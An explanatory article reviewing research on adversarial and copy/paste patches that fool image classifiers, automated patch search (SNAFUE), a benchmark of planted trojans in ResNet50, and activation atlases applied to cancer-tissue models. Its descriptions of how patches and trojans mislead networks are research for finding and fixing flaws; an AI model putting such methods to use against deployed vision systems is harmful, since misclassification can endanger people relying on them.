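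In the best-known demonstration from "Adversarial Patch", the network VGG16 classified a tabletop with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. "Adversarial Patch" also measured the success rate at each patch size on 400 random test images. A photograph of a real toaster, used as a control, did much worse than the optimized patches.

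The baseball's success is less surprising than the toaster's poor result suggests, because the baseball had an easier task. Brown and colleagues tried to get arbitrary photographs classified as "toaster", and most of those photographs were presumably far from that class. Carter and colleagues only had to move a photograph between two classes that the network already represented similarly. Their success rate of 2 in 5 would almost certainly be lower if the baseball had to get a random photograph classified as a shark. The studies also used different networks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

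The atlas patches have the advantage that people designed them from an understanding of the network. An optimized patch can succeed without anyone learning why, whereas the baseball patch came from a guess about a shared feature and could have failed. Olah told WIRED that saboteurs were unlikely to bother with the method, since easier and subtler ones exist. He also said that interpretability researchers often worry that they are fooling themselves. The pasted patches partly address that worry, because misreading an icon would often have produced a patch that did nothing.

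Carter and colleagues say that not all class comparisons reveal such patches, that some icons may have no effect, and that they tested only one model. People picked the tested patches because they looked promising, so the success rates are little help in estimating how often an odd icon in a new comparison will lead to a patch that works. Carter and colleagues expected a different approach to be better for finding patches systematically, and the 2022 paper *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* automated the search.

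## Later tests: automated patch search and cancer tissue

To find the baseball patch, someone had to notice an odd icon, guess which everyday object it resembled and try that object. Between 2021 and 2023, three studies led by Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gradually automated this work. The attacks targeted ResNets, a family of convolutional networks newer than InceptionV1 but also trained on ImageNet.

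### Patches from an image generator

Patches optimized pixel by pixel mostly look like noise or texture. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) instead uses BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images. The method adjusts numbers inside the generator until its picture, pasted into many photographs at random positions, makes a ResNet50 favour the target class. Because the generator has learned to generate objects, the patches tend to contain things a person can describe.

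Patches that turned "bee" into "fly" contained coloured circles. The researchers guessed that a traffic light might work too, and pasted one into a photograph of a bee. This changed the network's prediction from "bee", with a probability of 55%, to "fly", with a probability of 97%. People still chose the objects, and allowed themselves ten attempts for most pairs of classes.

The team compared this method with a baseline inspired by the 2019 atlas article, optimizing images to represent each class separately. Their patches suggested that a blue object could turn an Indian elephant into an African one, but the separate class images showed no more blue for African elephants than for Indian ones. The team thinks its method has an advantage because it optimizes each patch on photographs of the original class. That is plausible, but the baseline was much cruder than the two-class plot, which draws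 on real photographs and compares the classes directly. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether an atlas would have missed the blue object.

Casper and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness in five pairs of classes, including all three pairs from the atlas article. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,024 images, half of them altered by the attack, to choose between the two classes. With patch attacks, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points for whale and shark, 68 for frying pan and wok, and 69 for snorkel and scuba diver. These figures are for synthetic patches, so they don't show that the same training would protect a network against baseballs or noodles.

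### How the automated search works

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022), Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the step from a synthetic patch to a natural one. They used their method, Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE), on a ResNet18.

For example, to make photocopiers look like printers to the network, the program first makes 30 synthetic patches with the generator and keeps the ten that work best. It then runs these ten and 265,457 natural images through ResNet18 and records each one's embedding, the 512 activations just before the class scores. (The collection sizes given in the paper add up to about 20,000 fewer images.) The natural images' embeddings can be reused for every pair of classes, so the search takes much less computation than pasting every image into every photograph.

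Some of the 512 activations vary a lot among the ten synthetic patches and are probably incidental to the attack. The program therefore multiplies activation $j$ by a weight

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{s_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

where $\mu_j$ is its mean over the ten patches and $s_j$ is its standard deviation. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, and one whose standard deviation exceeds its mean gets zero. Synthetic patches that fool the network more also count for more.

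The program next picks the 300 natural images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to any of the synthetic ones. It skips images for which the network already ranks "printer" among its ten most likely classes, because otherwise the search could simply return pictures of printers. It then pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of photocopiers and keeps the ten that raise the probability of "printer" the most. In this example, the search found that pasting in images of cats raises that probability.

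Some of the other results resemble the baseball example, and some resemble the noodles. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) note that adding young children makes the network label a bicycle built for two a "tricycle", which they attribute to a bias in the training data. Adding black and white birds makes it label a great white shark a "killer whale", presumably because it represents the birds and the whale's markings in similar ways. This division is sensible, but it is based on what the patches look like, so it is no better supported than the original explanation of the noodles.

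A person still has to work out what a set of patches has in common. For redbones and vizslas, two similar dog breeds, the patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the authors couldn't tell which of these mattered.

### Success rates and the control

Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of from earlier work, including three from the atlas article. It found working patches for all nine, and in most cases their features were similar to those that people had found. The atlas article had tested only InceptionV1. ResNet18, the network Casper and colleagues used, evidently has weaknesses between the same classes, though a patch that works on both networks may work on each for a different reason.

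The 2022 study also included a much broader search. Each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was paired with the five target classes that ResNet18 most confused with it, giving 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. A patch's success rate was the share of photographs labelled as the target with the patch minus the share labelled that way without it. The main measure was how many patches had a success rate of at least 50%. Only 3,451 (6.9%) did, compared with about 19% of the best patches for each pair.

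These figures are not directly comparable with the 2 in 5 from the atlas article, though they look worse. The 2 in 5 is the share of photographs in which a patch changed the answer, and a patch with that rate would count as a failure here.

As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them at the same ratio. Of these, 10.4% reached the 50% level, about one and a half times the rate for the images SNAFUE found. This result counts against SNAFUE more as an attack than as a way of finding flaws. Pasting in a picture of a printer is a more reliable way to get the label "printer", but it reveals little about the network, whereas a picture of a cat that produces the same label reveals something odd. Some of SNAFUE's successes are also less surprising than they should be, because its filter can miss pictures of the target. For instance,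 pictures of African elephants caused the network to label a hippopotamus "Indian elephant".

A different control could show how much the search itself contributes: the program would screen 300 random natural images in the same way and keep the best ten. Screening may account for much of the patches' success. In a test on 100 pairs of classes, the patches improved as the program screened more natural images, but starting with 64 synthetic patches instead of 4 made little difference. The authors suggest that the synthetic patches were redundant, which could also explain why their number mattered little. Both the 6.9% and the 10.4% are probably somewhat inflated, because the program picked its patches using the same 50 photographs that the study used to measure success.

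Natural patches did far worse between unrelated classes. The team paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, such as "fire engine" and "street sign", partly because a vehicle that fails to recognize a pedestrian is dangerous. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, although the synthetic patches usually worked. This supports the idea that the baseball succeeded largely because the network already represented whales and sharks similarly. In the 2021 study, even pasting small pictures of the target class into arbitrary photographs gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%.

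### Features missing from the dataset

The 2023 paper objects more broadly to interpretability tools that depend on a particular dataset. Such tools can only show how a network treats features in that dataset, but deployed systems often fail on features that nobody thought to include in it. Someone who already has the data may also do as well by looking directly at how the network handles it.

This objection applies to activation atlases, since a feature that appears in none of the sampled photographs gets no icon. But the baseball example shows that the objection is overstated for combinations of features. ImageNet has many photographs of baseballs and many of whales, but presumably few of both together. The atlas showed how a familiar feature affected the scores of two classes, and the researchers used this to work out a combination that the dataset probably lacked. They would have been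 unlikely to find it by going through the network's mistakes on existing photographs.

SNAFUE can similarly find new combinations, but as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, it can't find a feature that is missing from its candidate images. It can also miss one that is there. The team trained ResNet18 to give wrong answers whenever certain small pictures appeared, then added those pictures to the candidates. The program screens only the 300 candidates most similar to the synthetic patches. It found a clownfish, which ranked 63rd, but missed a strawberry, a green star and a smiley face, which ranked between 2,592nd and 36,106th.

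Planted faults like these are called trojans, and the 2023 paper introduced a benchmark of 12 of them. One causes a ResNet50 to classify images with a smiley face as "bullfrog", and another causes it to classify any photograph containing a fork as "cicada". The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods, which highlight important parts of an image. Even on images that contained the planted picture, most of these methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating it.

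They then tested nine methods, including SNAFUE, that generate or search for triggering features. For each method, 100 people used the results to try to pick the real trigger from eight options. The best methods did much better than guessing, but none helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The authors add that real flaws may be harder to find, because trojans tend to be unusually strong associations.

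Activation atlases were not among the tools in the benchmark. An atlas made from clean photographs would miss the smiley face. Even in the altered training set, only one image in 3,000 had the face, which covered about 8% of that image. A million vectors, each from a random position in a different image, would include about 27 from the face, and averaging could easily hide so few. The fork would be a fairer test because forks appear in ordinary photographs, and a fork icon with a strong attribution to "cicada" ought to stand out.

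The benchmark did include pictures of single neurons inside the network, but they helped little. Casper and colleagues suggest that this is partly because networks usually recognize a feature through several neurons together. An atlas icon represents a pattern across a whole layer, so the poor result for single neurons isn't much evidence against atlases.

### Lists of concepts for each class

Other researchers have tried to list the features a network uses for each class without first looking for a way to fool it. The *LENS Project*, a website by Thomas Fel, Agustin Picard and colleagues based on three papers from 2023, shows the ten most important "concepts" that a ResNet50 uses for each ImageNet class. It illustrates each concept with a synthetic picture and example crops from photographs. The concepts for "espresso" include black coffee, foam and the handle, and the site describes the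 handle as a bias. An importance of 30% means that a concept contributes 30% of the summed logits over all images that the network assigned to the class. The site makes it easy to see which concepts matter for one class, but not which ones separate it from another.

### Atlases of cancer tissue

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (March 2026) applied the atlas method to microscope images of stained tissue. The researchers used UNI, a vision transformer trained on pathology images, and added one layer that they trained to produce class scores. They made one atlas for nine tissue types found in colorectal cancer samples and others for sets of up to 11 cancers.

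A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and repeatedly exchanges information among them. It also keeps a "class token", a vector that gathers information from the whole image. The researchers built their atlases from this token, so each activation vector describes an entire tissue image instead of one position in it. They arranged the vectors with t-SNE and averaged those in each cell of a grid, which was 10 by 10 for the tissue types and 20 by 20 for the cancers.

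They also changed how the icons are made. With $v$ as the average vector of a cell and $h$ as the vector that the growing image produces, their program minimizes the squared distance

$$\lVert h - v \rVert^2$$

The 2019 objective gives an image a higher score for activating the neurons more strongly, as long as the activation vector points in roughly the right direction. Squared distance penalizes vectors that are too long or too short. The resulting icon should exaggerate less, which is sensible when pathologists will compare it with real tissue.

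The researchers looked at the tissue types in all 24 layers of the model and chose layer 14. Earlier layers mostly showed simple structures, while later ones gave more detailed but more fragmented maps. The researchers wanted a layer that separated the classes well without being too specialized, so the tissue types separate neatly on the atlas partly because of that choice.

### What four pathologists saw

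Four pathologists independently assigned a class to each icon, and the study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of labels that agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected to agree by chance, given how often the pathologists used each label. If they agreed 70% of the time and 40% was expected by chance, kappa would be 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

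| Images | Labels to choose from | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real tissue | Nine tissue types | 0.75 |
| Atlas icons | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Synthetic images of single classes | Nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Atlas icons, five cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.82 |
| Atlas icons, five cancers | All separate | 0.59 |
| Atlas icons, eight cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.30 |
| Atlas icons, 11 cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
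| Atlas icons, 11 cancers | All separate | 0.11 |

Adenocarcinomas are cancers of gland-forming tissue, and they can look alike even when they come from different organs. The study's abstract reports the 0.82 for coarse groups of cancers, but the other two coarse groupings scored far lower. Merging the adenocarcinomas leaves four groups in both the five-cancer and the eight-cancer sets, so the number of labels can't explain the gap. The five-cancer set contrasts adenocarcinoma with lymphoma, sarcoma and melanoma, which look quite different. The eight-cancer set includes two kinds of kidney cancer, and its adenocarcinoma group covers five of the eight cancers. Kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, even if people often agree.

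The pathologists' labels can also be used to check attribution. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* labels each cell of the InceptionV1 atlas with the class it most supports, but didn't compare those labels with experts' judgements. On the tissue atlas, attribution-based labels agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another, though agreement fell for finer classes. This is encouraging for class activation atlases, which depend on attribution, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the features the pathologists saw.

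### Real likeness or blurred icons

The cancers that overlapped on the atlases were also hard for the pathologists to tell apart in real images. The researchers conclude that the overlap reflects real likeness between the cancers rather than an artefact of the visualization. Likeness surely explains some of the overlap, since colon and rectal cancers, for instance, are both adenocarcinomas from neighbouring parts of the bowel.

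But averaging could produce the same pattern. Similar cancers have similar activation vectors, so they are more likely to share a cell, whose icon then represents a mixture of them. Pathologists might disagree about the mixture even if they could label each of the original images. The correlation between overlap and disagreement on real tissue therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

The model's accuracy is another reason for caution. It classified 86% of images correctly in the 11-cancer task, yet agreement on the icons was barely above chance, so the model clearly has information that the pathologists couldn't get from the icons. Some of it may only become usable after layer 14, and some may have been lost in averaging or in drawing the pictures.

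The synthetic images of single classes suggest that drawing the pictures is part of the problem. Agreement on the nine tissue types was only 0.31 for these images, compared with 0.75 for real tissue. The drop can't have come from averaging, which these images don't involve, or from similarity between the tissues, which was the same in both cases. The researchers could measure the effect of averaging by showing pathologists icons made from single vectors in a cell alongside the icon made from the average of those vectors.

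The tissue atlases show attributions to each class, but the researchers didn't filter them by class or test any feature by pasting it into another image. Smooth muscle and the connective tissue around a tumour would be a good pair to compare, because the pathologists often confused synthetic images of the two. A two-class plot could suggest which feature the model uses to tell them apart, and altering that feature in real tissue images would test whether it does.
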